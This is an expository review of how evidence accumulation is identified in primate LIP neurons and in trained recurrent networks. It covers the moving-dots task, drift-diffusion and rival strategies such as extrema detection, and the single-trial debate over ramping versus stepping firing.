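# Evidence accumulation in primate neurons and in trained recurrent networks: how it is identified, and when the comparison fails

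## The moving-dots task, the accumulation model and recurrent networks

Evidence accumulation is a proposed mechanism for making decisions from noisy information. The decider adds up successive pieces of evidence and chooses once the total reaches a set level. Psychologists developed the idea to explain how long people take over simple judgements and how often they err. Since the late 1990s, neuroscientists have looked for the running total in the brains of monkeys, especially in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a patch of cortex that helps to direct the eyes. More recently, researchers have looked for it in artificial neural networks trained on the same tasks. The idea remains the usual starting point in the field. For example, *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations* (So, Zylberberg and Shadlen, 2026) opens with it before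 examining how far it generalises.

### The task

Much of the evidence comes from the random dot motion task. A monkey or a person looks at a point at the center of a screen. Two targets appear, one on each side, followed by a cloud of flickering dots. Some of the dots move together to the left or right, while the rest land in random places. The viewer judges the overall direction and reports it, usually with a saccade (a quick eye movement) to the target on that side. A monkey gets juice for a correct answer.

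The difficulty of the task depends on coherence, which is roughly the share of dots that move together. *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, by Steinemann, Stine and colleagues, defines it as the probability that a dot on one video frame reappears three frames (40 milliseconds) later shifted in the direction of motion instead of at a random spot. Typical values include 0%, 3.2%, 25.6% and 51.2%. At 3.2%, only about one dot in 31 carries the signal. At 0%, there is no right answer, and the experimenters reward either choice half the time.

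Because chance determines what each dot does, the motion on the screen varies from moment to moment even when the coherence stays the same. Motion-sensitive neurons, many of them in visual area MT, add more noise. The information available to the brain at any instant, called the momentary evidence, is therefore a poor guide to the answer. In the usual account, it corresponds to the difference in firing between neurons that prefer rightward motion and neurons that prefer leftward motion.

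Versions of the task differ in who ends the trial. In the response-time version, also called free response, the viewer answers whenever ready, and the experimenter records both the choice and the delay. In the fixed-duration version, the dots stay on for a set period and the viewer answers only afterwards, often after waiting for a cue. A variant changes the duration at random from trial to trial. A response time gives at least a rough idea of when deliberation ended. With a fixed duration, the viewer may have decided long before the dots went off, and the behaviour doesn't show when.

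### Drift, noise and a bound

The drift-diffusion model turns accumulation into arithmetic. Write x for the decision variable, the quantity that determines the choice. It starts at zero and changes over each short slice of time dt by

dx = kC dt + dW

C is the coherence, positive for rightward motion and negative for leftward, and k is the decider's sensitivity. The product kC is the drift, the steady part of the change in x. The term dW is a random number with mean zero and variance dt, drawn anew for each slice. The decider chooses right when x reaches +B and left when it reaches −B. If the dots disappear before x reaches either bound, the decider chooses right if x is positive and left if it is negative.

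Why add the pieces up at all? Over time t the drift contributes kCt, which grows in proportion to t, while the typical size of the summed noise grows only with the square root of t. Waiting improves the ratio. There is also a deeper justification, which Howard, Luzardo and Tiganj (2018), in *Evidence accumulation in a Laplace domain decision space*, set out. A decider who wants to compare two hypotheses should multiply together the likelihood ratios of all the independent observations so far, and multiplying ratios is the same as adding their logarithms. For the model above, an increment dx shifts the log odds of "right" over "left" by 2kC dx if the decider knows how strong the motion is. A total of x is then worth 2kCx in log odds, and at the bound the log odds are 2kCB. The formula for accuracy follows at once:

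P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2kCB))

In real experiments the coherence changes unpredictably between trials, so the decider doesn't know C, and the same total can justify more or less confidence. The formula still gives the right accuracy at each coherence, but x is no longer exactly the log odds.

The mean time to reach a bound also has a short formula:

mean decision time = (B / kC) tanh(kCB)

The response time is the decision time plus a non-decision time, which covers the delay before motion signals arrive and the time needed to start the eye movement. Palmer, Huk and Shadlen (2005) derived both formulas in this form in *The effect of stimulus strength on the speed and accuracy*, assuming that coherence changes only the drift. As coherence approaches zero, the mean decision time approaches B², so B is the square root of the mean decision time for a stimulus that contains no information.

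Some numbers make this easier to picture. Steinemann and colleagues estimated k at about 13.4, B at 1.03 and the non-decision time at 0.317 seconds for one of their monkeys. Put into the formulas, these values give:

| Coherence | Correct | Mean decision time | Mean response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 1.06 s | 1.38 s |
| 3.2% | 71% | 1.00 s | 1.31 s |
| 6.4% | 85% | 0.85 s | 1.17 s |
| 12.8% | 97% | 0.57 s | 0.88 s |
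| 25.6% | 99.9% | 0.30 s | 0.62 s |

At 3.2% coherence, the drift over one second adds up to 0.43, while the noise has a standard deviation of 1, so the total reaches the wrong bound on 29% of trials. At 25.6%, the drift over one second would be 3.4, and noise hardly ever overcomes it. The table is an illustration, not a prediction for this animal, because the estimates come from a fuller model in which the bound falls with time, which shortens slow decisions the most.

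In the model, a decider can trade speed for accuracy by raising a single parameter, the bound B. Doubling B to 2.06 raises accuracy at 3.2% coherence from 71% to 85%, but lengthens the mean decision time from 1.0 to 3.4 seconds.

The model is also fairly easy to falsify. Palmer and colleagues pointed out that the product kB sets the position of both the accuracy curve and the decision-time curve along the coherence axis, so neither can shift without the other. Accuracy passes 75% at a coherence of about 0.55/kB, and decision time falls to half its maximum at about 1.92/kB, so the ratio of the two thresholds should always be close to 3.5. With the monkey's values, the thresholds are 4% and 14%. Kang, Petzschner and colleagues (2017) used the same coupling in *Piercing of Consciousness as a Threshold-Crossing Operation*. Five people watched dots for a duration they could not control, gave their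 answer, and then set a clock hand to its position at the moment they felt they had decided. Kang and colleagues fitted the model to those reported times alone. The resulting parameters predicted the accuracy of four of the five people, which suggests that these four had often stopped deliberating while the dots were still moving.

### Two accumulators and a falling bound

A single total that can be positive or negative is convenient for algebra, but neurons cannot fire at a negative rate, so many researchers use a race between two accumulators instead. One adds up evidence for left minus evidence for right, the other adds up right minus left, and the first to reach its own positive bound determines the choice. The two share much of their noise, so when one goes up the other tends to go down. Steinemann and colleagues set the correlation between the two accumulators' momentary evidence at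 −0.71. At −1, the accumulators would be mirror images, and the race would reduce to the single total with two bounds. At any weaker negative correlation, they keep some independence and can both be high at once.

The race also makes it easier to see what urgency means. Churchland, Kiani and Shadlen (2008) recorded from LIP while monkeys chose between two or four directions, and found that firing rates rose as time passed in a way that might impose a deadline on the decision. Urgency is a push of this kind, one that grows with time whatever the evidence. Adding the same growing amount to both accumulators brings each of them closer to its bound without favouring either. Lowering the bound has the same effect, which is why modellers often speak of collapsing bounds. Steinemann and colleagues used the simplest form, a straight decline:

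B(t) = B₀ − αt

For the monkey in the worked example, α was 0.42, so the bound fell from 1.03 to 0.61 after one second of accumulation. The other monkey's bound started much higher, at 1.76, but its α was 1.36, so the bound fell to 0.40 in the same time. The falling bound can be understood as a way to avoid wasting time. If a long wait has produced no answer, the motion is probably weak, and waiting longer will help little.

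In a model with flat bounds, no bias and the same parameters on every trial, errors take as long on average as correct choices at a given coherence. In the data, errors tend to be slower. Falling bounds produce slow errors because noise can reach the bound more easily late in the trial, when it is lower. Kang and colleagues therefore used flat bounds to fit the average times of correct choices, and falling bounds to fit errors and the full spread of times. However, a modeller who can choose the shape of the bound can fit more patterns, including some that accumulation did not produce.

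### Mechanisms that can pass for accumulation

*Differentiating between integration and non-integration strategies in perceptual decision making* (Stine, Zylberberg and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways to decide without adding up evidence. In extrema detection, the decider looks at samples of momentary evidence one at a time, discarding each, until a single sample exceeds a threshold and alone determines the choice. If the dots go off first, the decider guesses. Strong motion makes an extreme sample more likely, and more likely to point the right way, so this decider, like one that accumulates evidence, is faster and more accurate on easy trials.

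In the other strategy, the snapshot, the decider takes one sample at a random moment fixed before the trial begins and answers according to which side of a criterion the sample falls on. The decider doesn't search for a good sample. The strategy also doesn't constrain how the sampling times are distributed, so an analyst can choose whichever distribution fits the data.

The discrete-step account, a different kind of rival, holds that LIP neurons signal a decision with an abrupt jump in firing and do not show the decision forming. Averaged over many trials, an LIP neuron's firing rate ramps up gradually, as a running total should, but an average can ramp even when no single trial does. If a neuron jumps from 20 to 60 spikes per second on each trial, at a moment equally likely to fall anywhere between 200 and 600 milliseconds, then by 400 milliseconds half the trials will have jumped and the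 average will be 40. *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements* describes the same ambiguity in dopamine recordings, where a statistical classifier classified about half of single trials as more like ramps and half as more like steps.

Attractor competition is the hardest alternative to distinguish from the accumulation model, because it also accumulates evidence, up to a point. Wong and Wang's *A Recurrent Network Mechanism of Time Integration in Perceptual Decisions* reduces a simulation of 2,000 spiking neurons to two variables, one for each of two groups of cells. Each group excites itself and suppresses the other through shared inhibitory cells. The network cannot stay balanced for long, and one group ends up highly active while the other goes nearly silent. The balanced state is like a ball resting on a mountain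 pass, with a valley on either side. Near the top, the slope is gentle, so small pushes from the evidence add up over hundreds of milliseconds, even though the slowest single process in the model decays over 100 milliseconds. Further down, the slope moves the ball more than the evidence does.

In the drift-diffusion model, a piece of evidence moves the total by the same amount whenever it arrives before the bound is reached, but on the slope of an attractor network its effect depends on when it arrives. *Neural circuit dynamics underlying accumulation* uses a network of this type to reproduce the LIP finding that a motion pulse (a brief, weak addition of motion) affects the neurons less when it comes late. That result alone doesn't rule out perfect summing to a bound, because there too a late pulse can't affect decisions that have already ended. Slow errors don't distinguish the two models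 any better, since Wong and Wang's network produces them with a fixed threshold and no urgency.

### Recurrent networks and how to read them

A recurrent neural network is an artificial network whose activity at one time step feeds into the next. It has a hidden state h, a list of numbers with one entry per unit, which it updates each time an input u arrives:

h(t) = f(W h(t−1) + U u(t) + b)

W and U are tables of connection weights, b is a set of constants, and f is a simple function that usually squashes its argument into a limited range. Everything the network retains about the past is in h.

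A single unit without the squashing follows h(t) = w h(t−1) + u(t). If w is exactly 1, the unit is a perfect accumulator and follows the same random-walk rule that Howard and colleagues give for the brain. If w is 0.9, the unit leaks, and evidence from ten steps ago counts for only 35% of its original weight. If w is 1.1, early evidence grows by a factor of 2.6 over ten steps, and the unit's activity keeps growing in whichever direction it first moved. Training has to find weights close enough to the balanced case, w = 1, or find another way to do the task.

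Many networks use a more elaborate unit, the long short-term memory (LSTM). Wispinski, Stone and colleagues (2026) used 128 of these in a network that judges moving dots (*Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning*). Each unit has a memory, called its cell state, and three gates with values between 0 and 1 that depend on the current input and the previous hidden state. The forget gate multiplies the old memory, so a value of 1 keeps all of it. The input gate controls how much new material enters, and the output gate controls how much of the memory is passed to the rest of the network. With the forget gate at 1 and the input gate open, the cell adds each new item to its memory. An LSTM can therefore accumulate evidence easily, but a trained one may not, because the gates can also hold a single striking sample and shut out the rest.

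There are two common ways to train such a network. In supervised learning, the designer has to decide what the network should output at each moment of every practice trial, which in a fixed-duration task includes when to answer. An algorithm then traces the error back through the time steps and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it.

Reinforcement learning trains a network with rewards and lets it learn when to respond. At every step, the network of Wispinski and colleagues chooses left, right or wait, and it gets a reward of 1 for a correct choice. One part, the actor, sets the probabilities of the three actions, and another, the critic, estimates future reward. When an action turns out better than the critic's estimate, training makes that action more likely in similar circumstances. Later rewards count for slightly less, so waiting reduces the value of a correct choice. Neither method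 explicitly trains the network to add up evidence, so researchers find it interesting when a network appears to do so.

To find out, they need some way of reading a hidden state with dozens or hundreds of entries. The standard tool is a linear decoder, and it works in the same way on neurons. The researcher records the activity r of every unit along with the choice on each trial, and fits a logistic regression that gives each unit a weight β:

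DV(t) = log [P(right) / P(left)] = β₀ + β₁r₁(t) + β₂r₂(t) + …

The set of weights is a coding direction. It turns the activity of the whole population into one number at each moment, the decoded decision variable, in log odds. A value of 0 means the activity favours neither choice, and 2.2 means odds of about nine to one for right. Plotting this number over a trial shows how a decision forms, and a change of sign before the response may indicate a change of mind.

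The average decoded DV can rise gradually without any accumulation of evidence, because a decoder picks up any activity that correlates with the choice. If an extrema detector has to hold its answer until a cue, the share of trials in which it has already decided will grow over time, and will grow faster when the motion is strong. The average decoded DV will therefore climb gradually, and more steeply at high coherence, even though the detector never adds samples together.

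### Three claims in one

People who call a pattern of activity in a brain or a network "an accumulator" are usually making three claims, and each can be true without the others.

One claim is that the state sums evidence over time. Early and late samples must both count towards the same decision, and the state must hold their total. Extrema detection and the snapshot model do not satisfy this claim, and leaky or attractor-like networks satisfy it only in part.

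In the accumulation model, deliberation also stops at a bound. Once the total reaches some level, the decider is committed, and further evidence no longer affects the choice. An extrema detector has such a threshold but does not sum evidence, while a network that answers on a cue can sum evidence until the last frame and choose by the sign of the total, without any bound.

The remaining claim is that the state causes the choice. Decoding the decision from a population of neurons can't establish this, because the population might hold an accurate running total that it receives from elsewhere, while the eye movement depends on a different copy. Testing the claim requires stimulating or silencing the neurons, or altering the network's hidden state, and seeing whether the choice changes.

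## What choices and response times can show

Choices and response times can help show whether a decision-maker sums evidence and whether reaching a bound ends the summing. They can't show which neurons sum the evidence, and they are weaker evidence of summing than they seem, because the experimenter doesn't know how noisy the momentary evidence was inside the viewer's head. A viewer who uses only a little of some clean evidence can perform much like one who uses all of the evidence but receives it with more noise.

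### Waiting for one extreme sample

Suppose each sample of momentary evidence is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.5 when the motion is rightward. A decider who judges the direction from the sign of a single sample is right 69% of the time.

Now suppose the decider uses extrema detection, ignoring everything between −2 and +2 and answering with the first sample outside that range. Under rightward motion, a sample lands above +2 with probability 0.0668 and below −2 with probability 0.0062. The samples in between change nothing, so

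P(correct) = 0.0668 / (0.0668 + 0.0062) ≈ 0.915

The decider is right 91.5% of the time without adding any samples together. However, it has to wait for an extreme sample, which takes about 14 draws on average, while summing seven or eight samples would be just as accurate. A threshold of ±3 raises accuracy to 96%, but the average wait grows to about 155 samples, and summing 13 would match that accuracy.

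A score above 69% therefore does not prove summation. It should be compared with the best score that any strategy relying on one sample could reach, including strategies that wait for an extreme sample. The same applies to artificial networks, because a network without recurrent connections cannot hold a total but can still respond only when an input is extreme, if its response time is not fixed.

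If the stimulus ends after a set number of samples, and the extrema detector guesses whenever nothing extreme has turned up, the strategies compare as follows:

| Samples shown | One random sample | Extrema detection (±2) | Sum of all samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 69% | 63% | 87% |
| 10 | 69% | 72% | 94% |
| 20 | 69% | 82% | 99% |
| 40 | 69% | 89% | 99.9% |

The extrema detector gets better with longer viewing, just as an accumulator does, but only because fewer trials end in a guess.

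### Three versions of the task

Stine and colleagues simulated integration, extrema detection and the snapshot strategy in the usual versions of the task to find which standard results could distinguish them. In the fixed-duration version, with one second of motion, all three models produced S-shaped accuracy curves of similar slope. Extrema detection and the snapshot strategy needed a higher sensitivity k because they discard evidence, but nobody can measure k directly, so a modeller can set it to whatever value fits.

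Researchers often add a second test, the evidence-weighting curve (also called a psychophysical kernel), which plots how strongly evidence at each moment sways the choice. One way to get it is to take the stimulus fluctuations s(t) on trials that ended in a rightward choice, average them, and subtract the same average for leftward choices:

K(t) = E[s(t) | right] − E[s(t) | left]

Another method is to insert a motion pulse at a random time on each trial and use regression to estimate how much a pulse at each time shifts the choice. A decision-maker that sums all the evidence with equal weight should show the same effect at every pulse time, and many researchers have read this flat curve as a sign of integration.

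In simulations with 100-millisecond pulses, the curves looked flat for all three models. The snapshot model uses only one moment per trial, but if that moment is equally likely to fall anywhere, averaging over trials spreads the weight evenly. Extrema detection should favour early evidence, because the first extreme sample determines the choice. But when extreme samples are rare, this bias is slight, and noise from the many guesses hides it even in tens of thousands of trials.

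Varying the viewing duration doesn't help much to distinguish integration from extrema detection. Perfect integration predicts that sensitivity will grow with the square root of viewing time, and experimenters often find roughly that. But when Stine and colleagues fitted the integration model to data generated by an extrema detector, the fit looked excellent. The extrema model still did better in a formal comparison, so researchers are most likely to mistake extrema detection for integration when they never fit the alternative.

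The free-response version rules out the snapshot strategy, whose response times don't depend on coherence, but it doesn't rule out extrema detection. When Stine and colleagues fitted the integration model to the mean response times of a simulated extrema detector, the fitted model also predicted the detector's accuracy. Kang and colleagues relied on the same kind of prediction, so their result is not definitive evidence of integration. However, Stine and colleagues say that the study's main conclusion, about when people reach a bound, would still hold if people used extrema detection instead of integration.

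More data would help distinguish the two models, up to a point. With 100 trials for each signed motion strength, 63 of 200 simulated datasets did not strongly support either model. With 1,000 trials per strength, all but one dataset strongly favoured the model that had produced it.

### Pinning down sensitivity and delay

Extrema detection can mimic integration in free-response data because its sensitivity and non-decision time are both free to vary. It needs a higher sensitivity than integration, and a non-decision time typically 50 to 150 milliseconds longer to make up for its shorter decision times. Stine and colleagues designed an experiment to fix the values of both.

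Six people judged moving dots in alternating blocks of free-response and variable-duration trials. The dots were the same in both, so a correct model should fit both with one value of k. In another block, all the dots moved together and the participants had to respond as fast as they could without making mistakes. Deciding takes almost no time on such trials, so the response times, which averaged between 0.33 and 0.42 seconds, measure the non-decision time fairly directly.

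With these constraints, extrema detection failed at least one test for each of the six participants. It fitted all six participants' mean response times worse than integration did, and it generally predicted lower accuracy than they achieved. It also required sensitivities of 43 to 130, compared with 7 to 22 for integration.

Support for integration was more mixed. A perfect integrator fitted three participants very well, one of whom was an author. A leaky integrator fitted two others better, with time constants of 0.80 and 0.84 seconds. About 37% of a piece of evidence remains after one time constant. No model fitted the sixth participant well. The fits may overstate the leak, because even the speeded responses include a little decision time, and counting it as non-decision time makes the estimated time constants too short.

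### When the experimenter knows every sample

Much of this trouble arises because the experimenter usually controls the dots' motion only on average. Hyafil, de la Rocha and colleagues (2023), in *Temporal integration is a robust feature of perceptual decisions*, instead reanalysed data from tasks that present a sequence of separate samples, each with a strength the experimenter chose. Two monkeys watched seven motion pulses per trial, nine people judged the tilt of five to ten striped patches, and five rats compared the loudness of two speakers over 10 or 20 short sound samples.

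Their integration model is a weighted sum passed through a function σ that squashes it into a probability:

P(right) = σ(β₀ + β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + … + βₙSₙ)

Sᵢ is the evidence in sample i and βᵢ is its weight. The integration model fitted better than two alternatives for every monkey, person and rat, after a penalty for its extra parameters. One alternative was a snapshot model, which could favour any position in the sequence. The other was an extrema detector with a threshold, sensory noise and occasional lapses.

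That result alone is weak evidence for the integration model, because the weights are free parameters and the model matches the evidence-weighting curve almost by design. Tests that the model could have failed are more persuasive. In one such test, Hyafil and colleagues used the benchmark from the numerical example, calculating the highest accuracy that each rival model could reach on the sequences people saw. Eight of the nine people exceeded the maximum for the snapshot model, and six exceeded the maximum for extrema detection. One of the monkeys also exceeded the snapshot maximum.

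Another test used trials on which the strongest single sample favored one choice and the total favored the other. One monkey had 1,865 such trials and the other had 1,831. Both monkeys chose the option favored by the total on more than half of such trials, as did the people and the rats.

A third analysis split each sequence into early evidence E and late evidence L. If the decider adds them, the probability of choosing right is σ(E + L). If it uses only one half, picked at random, the probability is ½σ(E) + ½σ(L). When the early evidence overwhelmingly favours right and the late evidence is neutral, an adder chooses right nearly every time, while the other decider does so only 75% of the time, because on half the trials it uses the neutral half and guesses. When the probability of choosing right is plotted against E and L, adding produces straight diagonal contours, and using one half at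 a time produces contours that bend towards the axes. The contours were close to straight in all three species, though less clearly so for one of the monkeys, whose trials covered the plot unevenly.

Hyafil and colleagues reported that one of their tests, which examined how the weight given to a sample depends on its strength, was inconclusive. They had expected an extrema detector to give weak samples almost no weight, but the detector that best fitted the monkeys' choices had so much sensory noise that even weak samples often crossed its threshold. Its weights therefore rose with sample strength much as an integrator's would.

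Overall, there is strong evidence that animals and people combine early and late samples in these tasks. However, "integration" here means any weighted sum, including a leaky one or one that an attractor network computes, and the model has no explicit stopping rule.

### Whether late evidence counts

If a bound ends deliberation while the dots are still moving, later motion should not affect the choice. Kiani, Hanks and Shadlen (2008), in *Bounded Integration in Parietal Cortex Underlies Decisions*, tested this prediction in two monkeys that watched the dots for durations a computer chose at random between 80 and 1,500 milliseconds.

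The monkeys' sensitivity grew with the square root of viewing time up to about 420 milliseconds, and more slowly after that. Many researchers had attributed this kind of slowdown to leak, but leak and a bound predict opposite patterns in how evidence is weighted over time. A leaky accumulator has lost the early evidence by the end of a long trial, so late evidence should count most. If accumulation instead stops at a bound, early evidence should count most.

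Kiani and colleagues examined chance fluctuations in the dots on 1,811 trials with 0% coherence that lasted more than 700 milliseconds. Fluctuations near the start differed between trials that ended in left and right choices, and later fluctuations differed much less. They then added a 200-millisecond pulse of 3.2% coherence to every trial for one monkey. On long trials, pulses that began in roughly the first 360 milliseconds biased the choice, while later pulses had no detectable effect.

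Pulses stayed effective for longer when the motion was weak, as they should if weak motion takes longer to bring the total to a bound. If the monkey had stopped paying attention after a fixed time, a pulse at a given moment should have mattered equally at every coherence. Recordings from LIP were also evidence against a fixed deadline. When the dots were brief and the monkey could respond at once, responses tended to be later on trials where a neuron's firing reached its plateau later. The correlation was weak (0.16 at 0% coherence), and it disappeared when the monkey had to wait at least half a second before responding, by which time the decision should have been over.

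This is good evidence that the monkeys often committed to a choice before the dots went off, but weaker evidence about how they reached that choice, because an extrema detector also stops early, and stops later when the motion is weak. Kiani and colleagues note that an attractor network can end a decision without an explicit bound.

Not every task produces early stopping. The people in the tilt task gave later samples more weight, whereas a bound alone would give earlier samples more weight. Bronfman, Brezis and Usher (2016), in *Non-monotonic Temporal-Weighting Indicates a Dynamically Modulated Evidence-Integration Mechanism*, asked people which of two flickering disks was brighter overall. Early evidence counted most when the disks lasted one or two seconds, but at three seconds the beginning and the end both counted more than the middle, a pattern that standard accumulation models don't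 predict.

### Why a weighting curve has more than one explanation

It is tempting to read a weighting curve as a direct picture of how much the decider cares about each moment. Okazawa, Sha and colleagues (2018), in *Psychophysical reverse correlation reflects both sensory and decision-making processes*, proved that this is correct in one special case. For a drift-diffusion decider who responds the instant the total reaches a flat bound B,

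K(t) = (2σₛ² / B) w(t)

where σₛ² is the variance of the stimulus fluctuations and w(t) is the true weight at time t. Real responses come after a variable delay, and dots shown during that delay can't affect the choice. Including them makes the curve fall over time even if the true weights are constant. Urgency has the opposite effect, since a lower bound gives each late fluctuation more influence. The two effects can cancel, leaving a flat curve that reflects neither.

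The remedy is to fit a complete model to choices and response times and check whether it predicts the curve. Okazawa and colleagues did this for 13 people judging dots. A model with constant weights reproduced the falling curve reasonably well, accounting for 57% of its variance. Letting the weights change over time helped for only one person.

In free-response tasks, a pulse can shift the response time as well as the choice. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* cites both effects in two monkeys as support for accumulation. The informative decisions are those that end well after the pulse, because an accumulator retains the pulse's effect, whereas an extrema detector either responds to the pulse or discards it.

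In the urgency-gating model, the decider keeps only a brief running estimate of the evidence and multiplies it by a signal that grows with time. *On the neural implementation of the speed-accuracy trade-off* explains that this model differs from a leaky integrator with a falling bound mainly in how fast the evidence leaks away. *Evidence against perfect integration of sensory information during perceptual decision making* notes that urgency gating and temporal integration make similar predictions when the evidence stays constant within a trial, as it does in most experiments, and uses motion pulses to tell them apart. Hyafil and colleagues object that very short memory can't explain why early evidence affects decisions made much later. Stine and colleagues found time constants of 0.8 seconds or more, which also suggest a longer memory, at least in their task.

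Some mechanisms may be impossible to tell apart using only choices and response times. Okazawa and colleagues simulated two leaky accumulators that inhibit each other. When the leak and the inhibition balance, the pair behaves like a single perfect accumulator and has the same weighting curve, so an experimenter cannot tell from these data which mechanism produced them.

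## Single neurons: gradual ramps or sudden steps

Neural recordings can help distinguish mechanisms that choices and response times cannot. For years, most experimenters recorded from one LIP neuron at a time while a monkey completed hundreds of trials, then averaged the neuron's firing across trials. These averages look much like a running total of the evidence. It is harder to tell whether firing on a single trial does too, and researchers have disagreed sharply about it.

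### What the averages look like

Many LIP neurons fire when a monkey plans to look at a particular part of the visual field, called the neuron's response field. Shadlen and Newsome (1996), in *Motion perception*, searched for neurons that kept firing while a monkey remembered a target's location and waited to look at it. They then placed one choice target inside the neuron's response field and the other well outside. Deciding on the inside target should raise the neuron's firing, while deciding on the outside target should lower it or leave it unchanged.

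Across 47 neurons, firing predicted the monkey's choice before the eye movement, and the prediction improved faster when the motion was strong. Shadlen and Newsome argued that this signal was neither purely sensory nor purely motor. Firing differed between the two choices even at 0% coherence, which is evidence against a purely sensory signal. A purely motor signal should depend only on the upcoming eye movement, but at 6.4% coherence, firing separated the two choices less well on the 587 error trials than on the 1,239 correct trials, although the eye movements were the same.

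*Neural Basis of a Perceptual Decision in the Parietal Cortex (Area LIP)* (Shadlen and Newsome, 2001) reports a larger study of 104 neurons, in which firing began to rise or fall about 175 milliseconds after the dots appeared. When the motion was strong, one neuron averaged 39 spikes per second before choices into its response field and 14 before the opposite choice. At 0% coherence, the averages were 32 and 18. The effect of coherence was smaller in the average over all neurons. In the second half-second of viewing, going from the weakest to the strongest motion raised firing by 2.7 spikes per second when the motion was towards the response field and lowered it by 4.2 when it was away. By the time of the eye movement, firing was nearly identical at all coherences for a given choice.

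That common level is weak evidence for a bound in this experiment because the monkeys had to wait before responding, and by then a finished movement plan could have replaced any trace of the evidence. In 2002, Roitman and Shadlen removed the wait by using the response-time version of the task, and recorded 54 LIP neurons. Firing again rose faster when the motion was stronger. Just before an eye movement into the response field, it reached the same level at every difficulty. In *Cause for pause before leaping to conclusions about stepping*, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2016) describe this common level as consistent with a bound on accumulated evidence.

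Neurons in the motion area MT respond to the motion currently on the screen, so their average firing stays roughly level while the coherence stays the same. LIP firing, by contrast, keeps changing under the same steady motion, and the difference in firing between choices persists after the dots have gone. Mazurek, Roitman and colleagues (2003) built a model on this contrast in *A Role for Neural Integrators in Perceptual Decision Making*. One group of simulated neurons mimics MT, and a second group, which mimics LIP, adds up the first group's output.

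### How steps can reproduce the averages

The discrete-step account can explain both the effect of coherence and the common final level. Suppose a neuron fires at 20 spikes per second until it jumps, once per trial, either up to 40 or down to 10. When the motion is strong, it always jumps up, at a moment equally likely to fall anywhere between 200 and 400 milliseconds. When the motion is weak, it jumps up on 70% of trials and down on the rest, at any moment between 200 and 800 milliseconds. The averages, in spikes per second, are:

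| Time after motion onset | Strong motion | Weak motion |
|---|---|---|
| 200 ms | 20 | 20 |
| 300 ms | 30 | 21.8 |
| 400 ms | 40 | 23.7 |
| 600 ms | 40 | 27.3 |
| 800 ms | 40 | 31 |

The average climbs more steeply for strong motion. If an experimenter keeps only the trials with an upward jump and measures the firing rate just before the eye movement, it is 40 at both coherences, which looks like a common bound.

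### Looking for diffusion in the variance

Averaging hides the random part of the signal, but the variance across trials should still reveal it. If firing rates follow a drift-diffusion process, they should spread further apart as noise accumulates. The difficulty is that spiking is itself irregular, so spike counts would vary even if the underlying rate were the same on every trial. Churchland, Kiani and colleagues (2011), in *Variance as a Signature of Neural Computations during Decision Making*, separated the two sources:

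variance of the underlying rate = measured variance of the count − φ × mean count

The left side is the variance in spike count that the rate alone would produce, and φ is a constant that describes how irregular the neuron's spiking is. For example, a neuron that fires at 30 spikes per second averages 1.8 spikes in a 60-millisecond window. If the measured variance is 1.2 and φ is 0.46, the median across neurons, spiking noise accounts for 0.83 of the variance and the changing rate for the remaining 0.37. Because φ can't be measured directly, Churchland and colleagues used the largest value that kept the variance of the rate from going negative at any point in the trial.

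They applied this method to 70 LIP neurons from the 2008 study of decisions between two or four directions. From about 170 milliseconds after motion onset, the variance of the underlying rate rose in a straight line, even at 0% coherence. They also measured how strongly the rate at one time correlated with the rate at another. For pure diffusion, the correlation between an earlier time s and a later time t, both counted from the start of accumulation, is

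correlation = √(s/t)

The rates at 300 and 400 milliseconds should therefore correlate at 0.87, and the rates at 100 and 400 milliseconds at 0.5. The neurons' correlations did fall in this way as the times moved further apart. If firing rose in a straight line whose slope varied between trials, the correlation would be close to 1 at every separation. If the variability came from noise that was independent at each moment and increased with time, the correlation would be close to 0. Under both mechanisms, the variance would also curve upwards. An attractor network was harder to exclude, because early in the decision its variance and correlations looked much like those of diffusion.

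Steps can also pass these tests under some conditions. Suppose that at 0% coherence a neuron's firing rate jumps once per trial, up or down by the same amount with equal probability, at a time drawn uniformly from the decision period. The variance of the rate across trials is proportional to the fraction of trials in which the jump has already happened, so it grows linearly with time. The correlation between the rates at an earlier time s and a later time t is √(s/t), exactly as for diffusion.

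Churchland and colleagues therefore ran a separate test on trials that ended in a choice into the response field, where every step should be upwards. Halfway through the transition, a stepping neuron is at its low rate on half the trials and its high rate on the other half, so its spike counts vary widely across trials. They estimated this variance by mixing spike counts from the start of the decision with counts from just before the eye movement, in proportions that reproduced the average. The mixed counts varied more than the real ones, and the difference was too large to attribute to chance. This is good evidence against a jump straight to the pre-movement level, but weaker evidence against a smaller jump followed by a further rise. They could not run the test on choices away from the response field, because firing on those trials has no fixed final level.

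Shortly before the eye movement, the variance dropped sharply if the monkey was about to choose the target in the response field, but not if it was about to choose the other target. A race between two accumulators would produce this difference, because the winner always ends at its bound, while the loser stops at whatever level it has reached.

### The case for steps

A more direct approach is to ask which kind of process best explains the spikes on each trial. A single trial has too few spikes to make the answer visible. For example, a smooth rise from 20 to 40 spikes per second over 250 milliseconds produces 7.5 spikes on average, and so does a jump between the same rates halfway through. In the first half, the rise produces an average of 3.1 spikes and the jump 2.5, but random spiking makes the count vary by more than 1.5. An analyst therefore has to combine many trials, using a model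 of each process.

In *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making* (2015), Latimer, Yates and colleagues fitted two such models to 40 LIP neurons. They chose neurons whose firing strongly distinguished the two choices and whose average firing rates ramped. The recordings came from a fixed-duration experiment in *Signal Multiplexing and Single-Neuron Computations in Lateral Intraparietal Area During Decision-Making* (Meister, Hennig and Huk, 2013). The dots lasted between 500 and 1,000 milliseconds, and the monkey responded half a second after they disappeared.

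Latimer and colleagues fitted a ramping model and a stepping model to the spikes and the coherences, without using the monkey's choices. In the ramping model, the firing rate follows the random walk of the drift-diffusion model and stays there if it reaches an upper bound. In the stepping model, the rate starts at an undecided level and jumps once to a high or a low level. Coherence determines the probability of jumping up and the distribution of jump times. Both models generate spikes at random at the current rate.

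The stepping model fitted 31 of the 40 neurons better, on a score that balances fit against complexity. By the usual standard, the evidence strongly supported stepping in 25 neurons and ramping in six. Both models predicted average firing over time fairly well, with stepping explaining 94% of the variation and ramping 78%. They differed more in predicting how the variance of the spike counts changed. The R² was 0.40 for the stepping model and −0.49 for the ramping model, which is worse than predicting a constant. In particular, the ramping model did not reproduce the fall in variance that the neurons showed during strong motion away from the response field.

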